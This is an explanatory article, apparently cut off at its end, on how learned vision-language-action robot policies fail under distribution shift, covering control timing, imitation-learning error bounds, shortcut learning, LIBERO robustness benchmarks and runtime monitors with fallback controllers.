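# How learned robot policies fail in novel situations, and how to design safe fallback behaviour

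## What a learned robot policy is and what counts as a failure

A learned robot policy is a neural network that turns what a robot senses into its next movements, using training data instead of rules written by an engineer. Most learn from demonstrations. People steer a robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the network until its movements resemble the demonstrated ones. The most capable designs are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Laboratories have used VLAs to fold laundry, build boxes and make espresso, sometimes in rooms absent from the training data. VLAs can also act wrongly in such rooms, and a robot arm that does so can hurt someone.

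### Programmed arms and learned policies

Most robots at work today are conventionally programmed. An industrial arm of this kind repeats motions that an engineer fixed in advance, such as moving to a point, closing the gripper, lifting, turning and releasing. A camera may correct the pick-up point by a few centimetres, but an engineer also programmed how the arm uses the camera's reading. The arm usually works in a fenced cell, and opening the gate stops it. If a part arrives askew, the gripper misses or crushes it, then does the same with the next one. Even when it fails in this way, the arm stays on a path that somebody could have drawn beforehand, and the fence stands outside that path.

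When a learned policy controls a robot arm, nobody can map the arm's path in advance, because the policy's network recomputes it from camera images every second or so. Engineers can still limit the arm's speed, force and reach from outside the network. But they often can't fence the arm off, because much of the reason for using a learned policy is to have the robot work around people, in places like kitchens and shops.

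Programmed arms are far more numerous. The International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's umbrella body, counted a record 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, up 9% from the year before, with more than 600,000 newly installed. The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026) quotes the federation's president, Jane Heffner, as saying that the total has more than doubled in seven years. The federation defines an industrial robot by its hardware, as a reprogrammable arm with three or more axes, so the total includes arms run by neural networks but doesn't show how many there are. They are very probably a small share.

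Far fewer figures are available for learned policies. Amazon announced its millionth robot in 2025, but the AI model it presented at the same time was meant to make the fleet's travel 10% more efficient, so the million figure doesn't count robots controlled entirely by a neural network. In December 2026, Amazon's robotics laboratory presented FAR-1, a model with 62 billion parameters. According to a secondhand report, Amazon said that FAR-1 runs about 500 production robots, a number that should be treated as provisional. Le Monde Informatique's *Amazon dévoile FAR-1, un modèle multimodal dédié à la robotique* (2026) describes the model as a base for perception (recognising objects, estimating distances, following motion) on which developers can build navigation and manipulation systems. It is unclear how much of the robots' movement FAR-1 itself produces. Even if it does run 500 robots, that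 is one for every 10,000 in the federation's count.

Some vision-language-action models (VLAs) already work near the public. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports that the Japanese startup Telexistence uses VLAs to run robots that handle tasks at convenience-store checkouts. But programmed robots still outnumber those running learned policies, so injury records come overwhelmingly from programmed machines, while most experiments on learned policies come from laboratories. The International Federation of Robotics warned in January 2026 that AI-driven autonomy makes testing, validation and human oversight more complex.

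### One control cycle

Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) published unusually clear timings for a vision-language-action model (VLA) in *π0*. Their company, Physical Intelligence, builds VLAs and tests them on real arms with two-fingered grippers. The basic cycle has changed little since 2024.

Each cycle begins with two or three camera images, the current angle of every joint, and the instruction. The larger part of the network, a vision-language model already trained on images and text from the internet, encodes the images and the instruction. A smaller part, the action expert, combines the result with the joint angles and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future movements. In π0, a chunk holds 50 movements, or one second of motion on a robot that takes 50 control steps per second. The computation took 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card: 14 to encode the images, 32 to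 process the whole observation, and 27 to generate the actions. The robot carried out the first 25 movements, discarded the rest, and started the cycle again with new images.

Black and colleagues ran these chunks "open-loop", meaning that once a chunk started, new camera images could not change the robot's actions until the next chunk.

The successor model, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), has about 5 billion parameters and accepts up to four camera views, each with up to six earlier frames. It also outputs 50 movements at a time, of which the robot executes 15 or 25. A simple conventional controller carries them out by pushing each joint toward its target, harder the further away the joint is, and damping the motion. Most of the robots in these trials took 50 steps per second, so a new chunk arrived every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. The longer and heavier UR5e arms took 20 steps per second,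 so 25 movements lasted 1.25 seconds. *RoboQuest* (2026) uses only simulated robots, with three camera views and chunks of 20 movements, again lasting one second.

All this limits how fast a policy can react. Suppose a hand enters the workspace of a π0 robot just after the cameras have delivered their images. The next images arrive half a second later, and the next chunk 73 milliseconds after that, so the robot cannot respond to the hand for about 0.57 seconds. A gripper moving at half a metre per second covers 29 centimetres in that time. Other models are slower. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) cites an effort to speed up OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, which still took at least 321 milliseconds per computation on a data-centre chip. *FASTER* (2026) argues that work on real-time VLAs has mostly pursued smooth transitions between chunks and has often overlooked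 or misunderstood reaction.

In the simplest arrangement, the robot pauses between chunks of actions while the network computes the next one. To avoid this, many systems compute the next chunk while the robot is still executing the last one, so the new chunk is slightly out of date when it starts. *VLASH* (2025) shows that if the computation takes Δ control steps, K actions planned for the interval from t to t+K execute from t+Δ to t+Δ+K, when the robot and the scene have both changed. At π0's speed, Δ is about four steps. Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds, during training, which helps the chunks join up but doesn't give the network newer images.

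### Training on demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording. At each step it holds the images, the joint angles, the instruction, and the movement that a human operator made the robot perform. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded movements as probable as possible given what came before them. In the notation of Ai and colleagues, it maximises the average over the dataset of

log π(a | o, C)

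where a is the recorded chunk, o the recent observations and C the instruction with any other context. The formula has no term for injury or breakage. It has none for success either. Whatever caution the policy shows, it has picked up from the caution of the people who gave the demonstrations.

Diffusion and flow-matching models generate continuous actions by starting from a chunk of random numbers and turning it into a usable movement in a few small steps. At each step, the network computes which direction to move the chunk in, based on the current chunk and the observation. π0 takes ten steps of the form A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o), where A is the current chunk, o is the observation and v is the network's output.

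Flow matching is attractive because it can represent the variety in human demonstrations, as *ACG* (2025) explains. If half the operators reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that averaged their paths would drive the gripper into the cup, but a flow-matching model can produce either route. Because the model starts from random numbers, two rollouts (complete attempts at the task) from an identical scene can differ, so one success is only weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed.

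Black and colleagues argue that high-quality demonstrations alone do not teach a model to recover from mistakes, since such demonstrations rarely contain any. They therefore pretrained π0 on a broad, uneven mixture of more than 10,000 hours of robot data, then trained it on carefully chosen examples. Ai and colleagues also included failed attempts and the robots' own earlier runs, with labels for quality (from 1 to 5) and for mistakes. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a related model that also learns from its own experience.

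In use, the prompt for π0.7 always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. This steers the model toward movements typical of the good recordings, but no part of the system checks whether the resulting movement meets either condition.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a policy's training data and those it meets in use. It comes in several sorts, which often arrive together:

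- Appearance: new lighting, colours or backgrounds.
- Geometry: a higher table, a camera that someone has knocked, an object in an unusual position.
- Objects: a tool or appliance that the training data never included.
- Instruction: unfamiliar wording, or a familiar scene with an unfamiliar request.
- Physical properties: a different weight, friction or stiffness.

When Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, the first three sorts changed at once. They gave it oddly phrased instructions, such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup", and instructions that contradicted its training. For example, every training example of clearing a table put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub, and the test asked for the opposite. Models often repeat the trained habit in such cases instead of following the instruction. π0.7 did markedly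 better than its predecessors on both kinds of instruction.

Shifts in physical properties are harder to detect because a camera may not register them. A full steel flask looks the same as an empty one. π0 takes images, joint angles and an instruction as input, but no force readings, so the extra weight can show up in its inputs only after the lift has begun and the arm lags behind its targets.

It's also hard to measure how large a shift is. Ai and colleagues admit that the breadth of their training data makes it difficult to quantify how novel a test instruction is, and the same surely holds for scenes and objects. "Unfamiliar" has a clear meaning for a policy trained on fifty demonstrations of one task, but it is partly a matter of judgement for a policy trained on thousands of hours of data from many homes.

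A robot's own small errors can also cause shift by carrying it into positions that no demonstrator visited. Shift does not always cause failure, as the trials in new kitchens show. It is dangerous because, unless someone adds a separate signal for uncertainty, the network keeps issuing commands as usual even when a scene resembles nothing in its training data. π0.7, for example, fills all 50 of its action slots on every cycle, whatever the cameras show, so an unfamiliar scene produces a full second of motor commands in the same format as any other.

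### Task failure and hazardous failure

In a task failure, the robot does not achieve its goal, whether or not anyone is in danger. In a hazardous failure, the robot moves, drops something or falls in a way that could injure a person. Either can happen without the other, as some invented kitchen examples illustrate.

Task failures and hazardous failures can occur separately or together. A robot told to put a sweet potato in an air fryer repeatedly closes its gripper just beside the potato until time runs out. This is a task failure, but not a hazardous one. Another robot slices a courgette perfectly, then sweeps the blade through the spot where someone is reaching for the salt as it goes to put the knife down. It completed the task but failed hazardously. A third drops a glass jar beside a person's bare feet, which is both a task failure and a hazardous one. A fourth needs two attempts to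 grip a shirt, but folds it properly and touches nobody. However clumsy it looked, it did not fail in either sense.

Most published results on learned policies measure only the task. For clearing a table, Black and colleagues gave one point for each of 12 objects that the robot sorted correctly. For packing eggs, they gave one point for each egg in its slot and one for closing the carton. None of their scoring rules deducts points for a collision or for moving close to a person. Ai and colleagues report success rates, progress through the task and throughput (successes per hour). They also prompt the model for a pace that only about 15% of the recorded episodes match or beat. These are sensible measures of whether a robot is useful, but the courgette robot would get full marks. A policy that succeeds nine times in ten may have endangered someone in several of the successful attempts, and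 the failed attempt may have been harmless.

### Monitor, fallback controller and safe state

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a policy while it acts and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. It can compare incoming images with the training data before they reach the network, inspect the chunk before it reaches the motors, or compare the robot's actual positions with the expected ones during execution. One way to inspect a chunk is to generate several from different random numbers and measure how much they differ. A monitor that runs only when the network runs also misses anything that happens in the half second between runs. Reading the sensors at every control step avoids this, provided the alarm can interrupt a chunk already under way.

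A fallback controller is a simpler controller that takes over from the learned policy and brings the robot to a safe state. When an alarm goes off, a switch discards the rest of the policy's current action chunk and sends the fallback controller's commands to the motors instead. Ideally, the fallback controller does not depend on whatever has just gone wrong. If it relies on the same network as the policy to interpret an unfamiliar scene, both can fail together.

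A safe state is a condition the robot can stay in without endangering anyone. For an arm bolted to a table, this often means standing still with the brakes on, but not if the gripper has closed on someone's fingers or is holding a tilted pan of hot oil. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power makes it fall. This is one reason engineers distinguish several kinds of stop.

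This arrangement protects a person only if detection, switching and braking together take less time than the robot needs to reach them. If the gripper from the earlier example is moving at half a metre per second and a hand is 20 centimetres in front of it, contact is 0.4 seconds away. The policy's next chunk may take 0.57 seconds to arrive, which is too late even if the chunk is perfect. A monitor that checks every control step gets its first reading within 0.02 seconds, which leaves about 0.38 seconds to recognise the hand and stop the arm.

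## Theory: why small errors grow in unfamiliar situations

Every movement a robot makes changes what its cameras record next. A skilled person controlled those movements in the demonstrations, but the learned policy controls them in use, so a small mistake can lead to images slightly unlike any in the training data, where another mistake is more likely. Theorists call this compounding error and have studied it mostly in idealised mathematical systems, with tests in video games, on simulated robot arms and on a few real arms in laboratories. Their conclusions about how fast the error can grow depend heavily on their assumptions.

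### The quadratic bound

The classic result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task takes T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1 unit. On the states that the expert visits, the policy picks a different action from the expert with average probability ε per step. The policy's expected cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The argument has four steps:

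1. Until its first error, the policy does exactly what the expert would have done, so the robot stays in states where the error rate ε applies.
2. Adding up the chances over T steps, the probability of at least one error is at most Tε.
3. After an error, the robot may be in a state that no demonstration covered. Nothing is known about the policy there, so assume the worst, a full unit of cost on every remaining step. That is at most T units.
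4. Multiplying the two gives Tε × T = T²ε.

If a policy has an error probability of ε = 0.001 per step and runs for T = 500 steps, or ten seconds at 50 steps per second, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, assuming errors are independent. The bound, εT², is 250 units of cost out of a possible 500. If each error added one unit of cost and the robot then recovered, the expected total would be only 0.5, provided the error rate stayed at 0.001 in the states the policy reached by itself.

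The figure of 250 is an upper bound. If errors are independent and every step from the first error onwards is lost, the expected loss is about 107 steps, because the first error often comes late or never. But a policy that errs half the time on the first step, and never again on the expert's states, has the same average error rate, and its expected loss can reach the full 250. The average error rate is therefore a poor guide to the expected loss unless one also knows where the errors fall.

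The cost can be defined in any way, such as one unit for each step the gripper spends too close to a person. A more serious limit is that ε is the error rate on the expert's states. In a new kitchen, even the first image may lie outside those states, and then step 1 of the argument fails. The theorem explains how a robot can drift from a familiar situation into an unfamiliar one, but it gives no error rate for a robot that starts in an unfamiliar one.

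### Corrections on the policy's own states

One remedy is to show the policy what to do after its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) does this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. DAgger runs the policy, and an expert labels each state the policy visited with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm then adds these examples to all the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the combined dataset, and repeats the process.

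This changes the bound to uTε, plus a constant, with ε now measured on the policy's own states. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. With u = 1, the example above gives 0.5 again. But u depends on the task. An expert can recover from a crooked grasp in a few steps, but not from a dropped glass jar, and if u is as large as T, the bound is 250 again.

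Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes do no physical damage. Using it on a physical robot means letting a half-trained policy run into situations it handles badly. The guarantee also requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, which would be hundreds in this example.

### When actions are continuous

The 2010 argument counts each action as right or wrong. That suits the buttons of a game controller, but a robot's joint targets are real numbers, and a policy will almost never match the demonstrator's targets exactly. Its error rate is then effectively 1, and the bound becomes 250,000 units, which is uninformative for a task whose total loss cannot exceed 500.

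Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measured the size of the error instead. Most of their assumptions look favourable:

- The system is smooth, deterministic and exponentially stable, meaning that the effect of any disturbance fades quickly, with or without the expert in control.
- The expert is smooth and deterministic too.
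- The learner has only the demonstrations. It does not know the system's dynamics and cannot practise.
- The learned policy is "simple": it reacts smoothly to the current state, has no memory, and any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

Even so, in some problems the error in use is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the achievable error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling set by how sharply the policy can react. Here T is the number of steps, so the factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

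The proof uses two systems that behave identically in every demonstration and differ only in a direction the expert never strays in. To copy the expert, the policy must cancel a coupling that had kept the first system steady. In one version of the construction, each step then multiplies an error in that direction by 1.5 + a in the first system and by a − 0.875 in the second, where a is the policy's reaction to the error. The error shrinks only if a is between −2.5 and −0.5 in the first system, or between −0.125 and 1.875 in the second. These ranges don't overlap, and nothing in the demonstrations shows which system the robot is in. A policy that did nothing would be safe in either system, but it would not imitate the expert.

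When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind, random commands did better than every trained policy. As training went on, the policy trained by ordinary imitation performed worse when run on the system, even though its error on held-out demonstrations fell. They built the system to be hard, so the results don't predict what happens in a kitchen, but they do show that low prediction error on demonstrations isn't evidence of safe behaviour.

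The theorem does not apply to most current VLAs. π0, for instance, turns random numbers into actions in a way that depends on the scene, and it executes those actions in chunks. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also avoid the problem. However, if the system itself is unstable, as a two-legged robot is, errors can grow by a factor of 2ᵀ in the worst case for any method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, even one with memory.

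### Why action chunks help, and what they cost

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved that executing actions in chunks can prevent errors from growing exponentially. The policy cannot react to its own errors while a chunk runs, so it cannot amplify them, and a stable system damps them. If the chunks are long enough, the error in use stays within a constant factor of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task. Predicting a chunk but executing only its first action doesn't help.

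This result depends on the system being stable. A conventional controller that pulls each joint towards its target, like the one in π0.7, can make the system stable, but contact with objects may make it unstable again. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues instead recommend disturbing the expert's movements during some demonstrations and recording the action the expert intended, so that the data include recoveries.

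Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested the assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks by changing one action by about the policy's typical error, replaying the rest, and measuring whether the deviation grew or shrank. Over 24 steps, the deviation clearly shrank in at most 5.5% of states in any dataset and clearly grew in 3% to 31%. In the remaining states, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify. Most of the growth came early and then levelled off, which is less alarming than exponential growth. But letting the policy replan at every step rarely made a growing error shrink. Designers therefore can't rely on either the arm's dynamics or new images to correct a small error.

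Chunks do improve success rates in practice, though perhaps for other reasons. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compares them with delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step from an image several steps old. On 90 simulated tasks, one-step policies succeeded 68.9% of the time, chunks 89.2% and delayed policies 94.0%. The paper's explanation is that an older image was taken when the robot had drifted less. In the worst-case analysis, a chunk or delay of ten steps cuts the factor by which errors grow over 20 steps from about a million to about 121. Delay alone did worse than chunks on some precise tasks, but mixing delays at random roughly closed the gap, including on a real arm.

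In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) attribute the benefit of executing actions in chunks, without replanning at each step, more to human demonstrators' pauses than to compounding error. A policy that receives only the last two frames cannot tell how long a pause has lasted, so if it replans at every step it may hover over a table leg until time runs out. When a scripted expert that did not pause gave the demonstrations, replanning at every step worked best on all four simulated tasks. Short chunks still helped with only 100 demonstrations, as expected if errors compound, but the effect was small with 200 or more. Three rounds of DAgger-style corrections fixed missed insertions but not the hovering. Giving the policy a longer memory reduced the need for chunks, both in simulation and on two real two-armed tasks.

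These accounts can all be partly right. They differ on how much compounding error matters once there is plenty of data, and Zeng and colleagues tested this directly on only one simulated task.

Executing actions in chunks slows the robot's reactions, as already seen in π0's timings. If the scene changes unexpectedly, the later actions in a chunk no longer match what the policy would choose from a current image, a mismatch that *DREAM-Chunk* (2026) formalises. *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking* (2025) describes the choice of chunk length as a trade-off between reacting quickly and sticking to one decision. This trade-off complicates safety, because shorter chunks let the robot respond sooner to a hand in its path but can also make a policy with a short memory switch back and forth between actions. The stability theorems concern small deviations that fade by themselves, so they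 don't cover a hand in the robot's path.

### Shortcuts and causal confusion

A policy can also fail without any drift, because it has learned to rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking. Hiding the dashboard improves the driving.

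The demonstrations cannot show which cue matters, because the light and the braking always occur together in them. The same is true of held-out demonstrations. Any of the 2ⁿ sets of n possible cues might be the true causes, and several may fit the data equally well. Telling them apart requires an intervention, such as switching the light on by hand and asking the expert what to do, or running the candidate policies and comparing the results.

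de Haan and colleagues produced the effect in the video game Pong by printing the player's previous action on the screen. The policy predicted held-out demonstrations better and played worse. They also cite results from a simulated car. With a record of its own past positions, the policy predicted the demonstrations better but averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 without the record, though the spread was wide. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls one common form the copycat problem, in which a policy with access to its history learns to repeat its last action. This makes longer memory a risky cure for hovering.

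In large robot datasets, the misleading cue may be the camera position. Suppose one laboratory films only drawers, from the left, and another films only cups, from the right. The viewpoint then predicts the task as well as the written instruction does. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) traces such shortcuts to little variety within each sub-dataset and large differences between sub-datasets. More data of the same kind would leave the correlation in place, but data that breaks it, such as drawers filmed from both sides, helps. Object positions can also act as shortcuts, and simulation experiments have measured how far policies rely on memorised positions.

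Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), some attribute them to distribution shift caused by the policy's own actions, and no fix designed for one case has been shown to work on another.

### What each mechanism predicts

None of these results gives a failure rate for a particular robot. The bounds are mostly worst cases, and the quantities in them, such as u or the error rate on unfamiliar states, are rarely known for a real kitchen. But the mechanisms should lead to different behaviour, which researchers can look for in trials.

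| Mechanism | Expected behaviour | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding error | A good start, then growing drift; more failures in longer tasks | Corrections on the policy's own states |
| Executing a chunk without new images | The robot reaches for where something was, then corrects at the next chunk | Shorter chunks; slower surroundings |
| Hesitation in the demonstrations | Hovering or repeated alignment until time runs out | Longer memory; more consistent demonstrators |
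| Shortcut or causal confusion | A smooth movement to the wrong place, often from the first step | Varying the misleading cue during training |

Several mechanisms can act in one rollout, so it is seldom possible to tell from a single failure which one caused it. The differences still matter for safety. Hovering is usually only a task failure. Drift may give a runtime monitor time to raise an alarm. A shortcut is probably harder to catch, because a monitor that compares several sampled chunks may miss the error if they all contain the same wrong movement.

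## Simulation experiments that change one condition at a time

In a simulator, researchers can turn a camera by ten degrees, keep everything else the same, and run the same policy thousands of times without breaking anything. If the policy succeeds less often, they know the camera change was responsible. All the robots in this section are simulated arms run by learned policies, except for one physical arm in a laboratory. Most of the experiments start from a single benchmark, LIBERO.

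### Why scores above 95% mislead

LIBERO, released in 2023, is a collection of tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate or a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. A program checks whether the robot has reached the goal. VLA developers mostly use 40 of the tasks, in four suites of ten. According to *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), LIBERO-Spatial varies where the objects are, LIBERO-Object varies which objects appear, LIBERO-Goal varies the goal within one fixed scene, and LIBERO-Long varies all three in longer tasks. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on LIBERO's demonstrations and report how often it succeeds.

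*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran six released models through 6,000 trials each and measured average success rates between 96.5% and 98.1%.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, object that these trials contain almost nothing new. Of the five things they use to describe a task (its instruction, its visual surroundings, its objects, the objects' starting positions and its criterion for success), only the starting positions change between training and testing, by amounts too small to see. In principle, a policy could score close to 100% by memorising 40 movements. A high score shows that a policy can repeat its training tasks reliably, but it is very weak evidence of how the policy would perform on unfamiliar ones.

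### Seven kinds of change

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, took ten openly available models, all fine-tuned on LIBERO, and changed one condition at a time:

- Camera: the fixed camera moves up to twice as far away, swings around the scene within a cone of 15 to 75 degrees, or turns by 2 to 10 degrees on the spot.
- Starting pose: the arm's joints begin at different angles.
- Instruction: a language model rewrites the command. In one version, a robot that should push a plate to the front of the stove must "propel the flat surface used for holding food" towards the area for adjusting the heat.
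- Light: the colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
- Background: the walls, floor or table get new textures.
- Image noise: blur, fog or glass-like distortion degrades the camera images.
- Layout: extra objects appear, or the target object stands somewhere else.

The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the ten models. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that outputs action chunks and normally uses a second camera on the robot's wrist. π0-FAST is a variant of π0 that generates actions as a sequence of discrete symbols.

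| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Light | Background | Image noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
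| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |

Averaged over all ten models, moving the camera lowered the success rate by 62 percentage points, and changing the starting pose lowered it by 60. Rewording the instruction lowered it by 25 points, and changing the background by 23. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which is fair when the camera turns a few degrees but not when it moves 75 degrees around the table.

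When the arm starts in a new pose, π0 fails more than nine times in ten, even though nothing on the table has moved. This fits the theory well, because the arm is outside the demonstrated states from the first step.

To test which images the models relied on, Fei and colleagues replaced camera images with black frames. With every camera black, success fell to almost zero. With only the fixed camera black, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of attempts. The wrist camera moves with the gripper, so its view is less affected by changes to the fixed camera's position or the lighting. OpenVLA-OFT's scores with and without a wrist camera support this explanation. But π0 also takes several images and still dropped to 15.8%, so a second view does not guarantee robustness.

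The layout scores combine the effects of adding extra objects and moving the target object. Extra objects barely affected five of the models, including π0, while moving the target object lowered scores much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions, one of the shortcuts described in the previous section.

LIBERO-Plus later turned these changes into a benchmark of the same name, with 10,030 tasks. It started with 14,000 candidates and removed those that all or most of the models could solve. The benchmark is therefore harder than a random sample of such changes, and a score of 70% does not mean that 30% of ordinary changes cause failure.

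### When two conditions change together

A new kitchen changes the background, the light and the camera angle at once. Fei and colleagues therefore measured whether two changes do more harm together than their separate effects would suggest. Let s₀₀ be OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, s₁₁ the rate with both, and S the sum of all four. Their measure is the covariance of the two changes among successful attempts:

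Δ = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] × [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S]

This simplifies to (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁)/S². It is zero if each change removes the same fraction of successes whether or not the other is present, and negative if each removes a larger fraction when the other is present.

OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 85.8% of the time with only a new background and 57.3% with only a moved camera. Given its 97.1% success rate without changes, independent effects would give 50.6% for the two changes together, but the measured rate was 37.7%. A new background seems to have little effect in the table above, but it lowered success by nearly 20 points once the camera had also moved. Δ was negative for all 15 pairs that Fei and colleagues tested, and statistically significant for 12. Multiplying single-change scores will therefore tend to overestimate how well a policy copes with a new room.

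### Which changes bring success down to zero

Only some of the changes tested in LIBERO-PRO reduce models that score above 90% on LIBERO to 0.0%, the result for which the paper is best known. Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 (a 2025 successor to π0), with 50 attempts per task. The table gives the range of their average success rates across the four suites, in per cent.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
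|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–99 | 82–98 | 93–98 |
| Colour, texture or size of the objects | 81–98 | 79–95 | 92–98 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 96–98 | 82–97 | 93–97 |
| Visual surroundings | 0–98 | 27–60 | 46–73 |
| Positions of the objects | 0 | 0 | 8–38 |
| A different task in a similar scene | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |

The zero scores came from moving the objects and from asking for a different task. OpenVLA also scored zero in one suite with new surroundings, but 98% in another.

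With the objects moved, π0.5 succeeded in 88% to 98% of attempts at four LIBERO-Goal tasks and in none at the other six. The averages don't show this odd split, and a user who tried only one of the four tasks would wrongly conclude that the policy could handle moved objects.

Zhou and colleagues also moved objects by increasing distances. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the displacement exceeded about 0.2 units, and π0.5 stopped succeeding at about 0.4. The arm went to where the object had been during training. The units are probably metres, as is usual in this simulator. If so, 0.2 units is 20 centimetres, which is not a small change in position, but is also a large distance for a robot with working cameras to miss by.

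π0 can score 70% on layout changes in LIBERO-Plus and 0% on position changes in LIBERO-PRO because the LIBERO-Plus score includes tests of extra clutter, which π0 handles well, along with displaced targets. The LIBERO-PRO score comes only from displaced objects.

Two examples in LIBERO-PRO come from one task involving salad dressing. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle without replacing it, the gripper still went to the usual spot and closed on nothing. The examples come with no count of how often such failures happen, but they match the earlier prediction that a policy relying on a shortcut would move smoothly to the wrong place.

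### Do the models ignore instructions?

Fei and colleagues conclude that models tend to ignore language completely. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed, and they report a large drop only on LIBERO-Long. They then asked for a different object that was also in the scene, for example tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero because the robot usually fetched the original object. Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with "xxx", and the robot still put the salad dressing in the basket.

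That is too broad, because the answer depends heavily on the suite. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains that in LIBERO-Object every target comes with its own arrangement of other objects, so a policy can identify the task from the layout. In LIBERO-Goal, ten goals share one scene, and only the instruction distinguishes them. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced all the instructions with one generic command, such as "do something". π0 still succeeded 43.4% of the time on LIBERO-Object but only 2.2% on LIBERO-Goal. For π0.5, the figures were 56.2% and 10.8%. The salad dressing task belongs to LIBERO-Object, where a policy needs the instruction least. Fei and colleagues' account also implies that a blank instruction doesn't hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance on LIBERO-Goal, and it's hard to see how that could be true.

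Models also differ in how much they use the instruction. In the trials of *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, OpenVLA-OFT still had a success rate of 61% to 64% on LIBERO-Spatial when the instructions were unreadable, mostly by succeeding at some tasks and failing entirely at others. On LIBERO-Object, π0.5 did use the instruction. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) also finds that language influences the actions, and suggests that LIBERO understates this influence because its instructions are short and formulaic and its scenes are simple.

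Other tests seem to show the opposite problem, that models fail when an instruction is paraphrased. Wang, Rao and colleagues ran their six models on LIBERO-Para, a benchmark that rewords LIBERO's instructions without changing their meaning. The models were within 1.6 points of each other on the original tasks but 31 points apart on the paraphrases. *LIBERO-PRO* likewise describes severe sensitivity to minimal paraphrasing in its introduction, although its tables show success rates of 82% or more.

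Much of the disagreement probably arises because some tests use stranger wording than others. The paraphrases in LIBERO-PRO are close synonyms, such as "grab" for "pick up", while those in LIBERO-Plus can be bizarre. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) added competing, irrelevant content to the instruction. Success dropped to almost zero for two of the seven models, while the other five kept 60% to 73% of their normal success. A model can also ignore an instruction's meaning and still fail on a paraphrase. Even a network that has learned little about what the words mean receives them as input, and an unusual string of words can push that input outside the training data.

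The swapped-target test matters most for safety. If a robot can carry on with its usual task after receiving a different instruction, a typed or spoken correction is not a reliable way to prevent an injury.

### Noise, delay and the search for the weakest part

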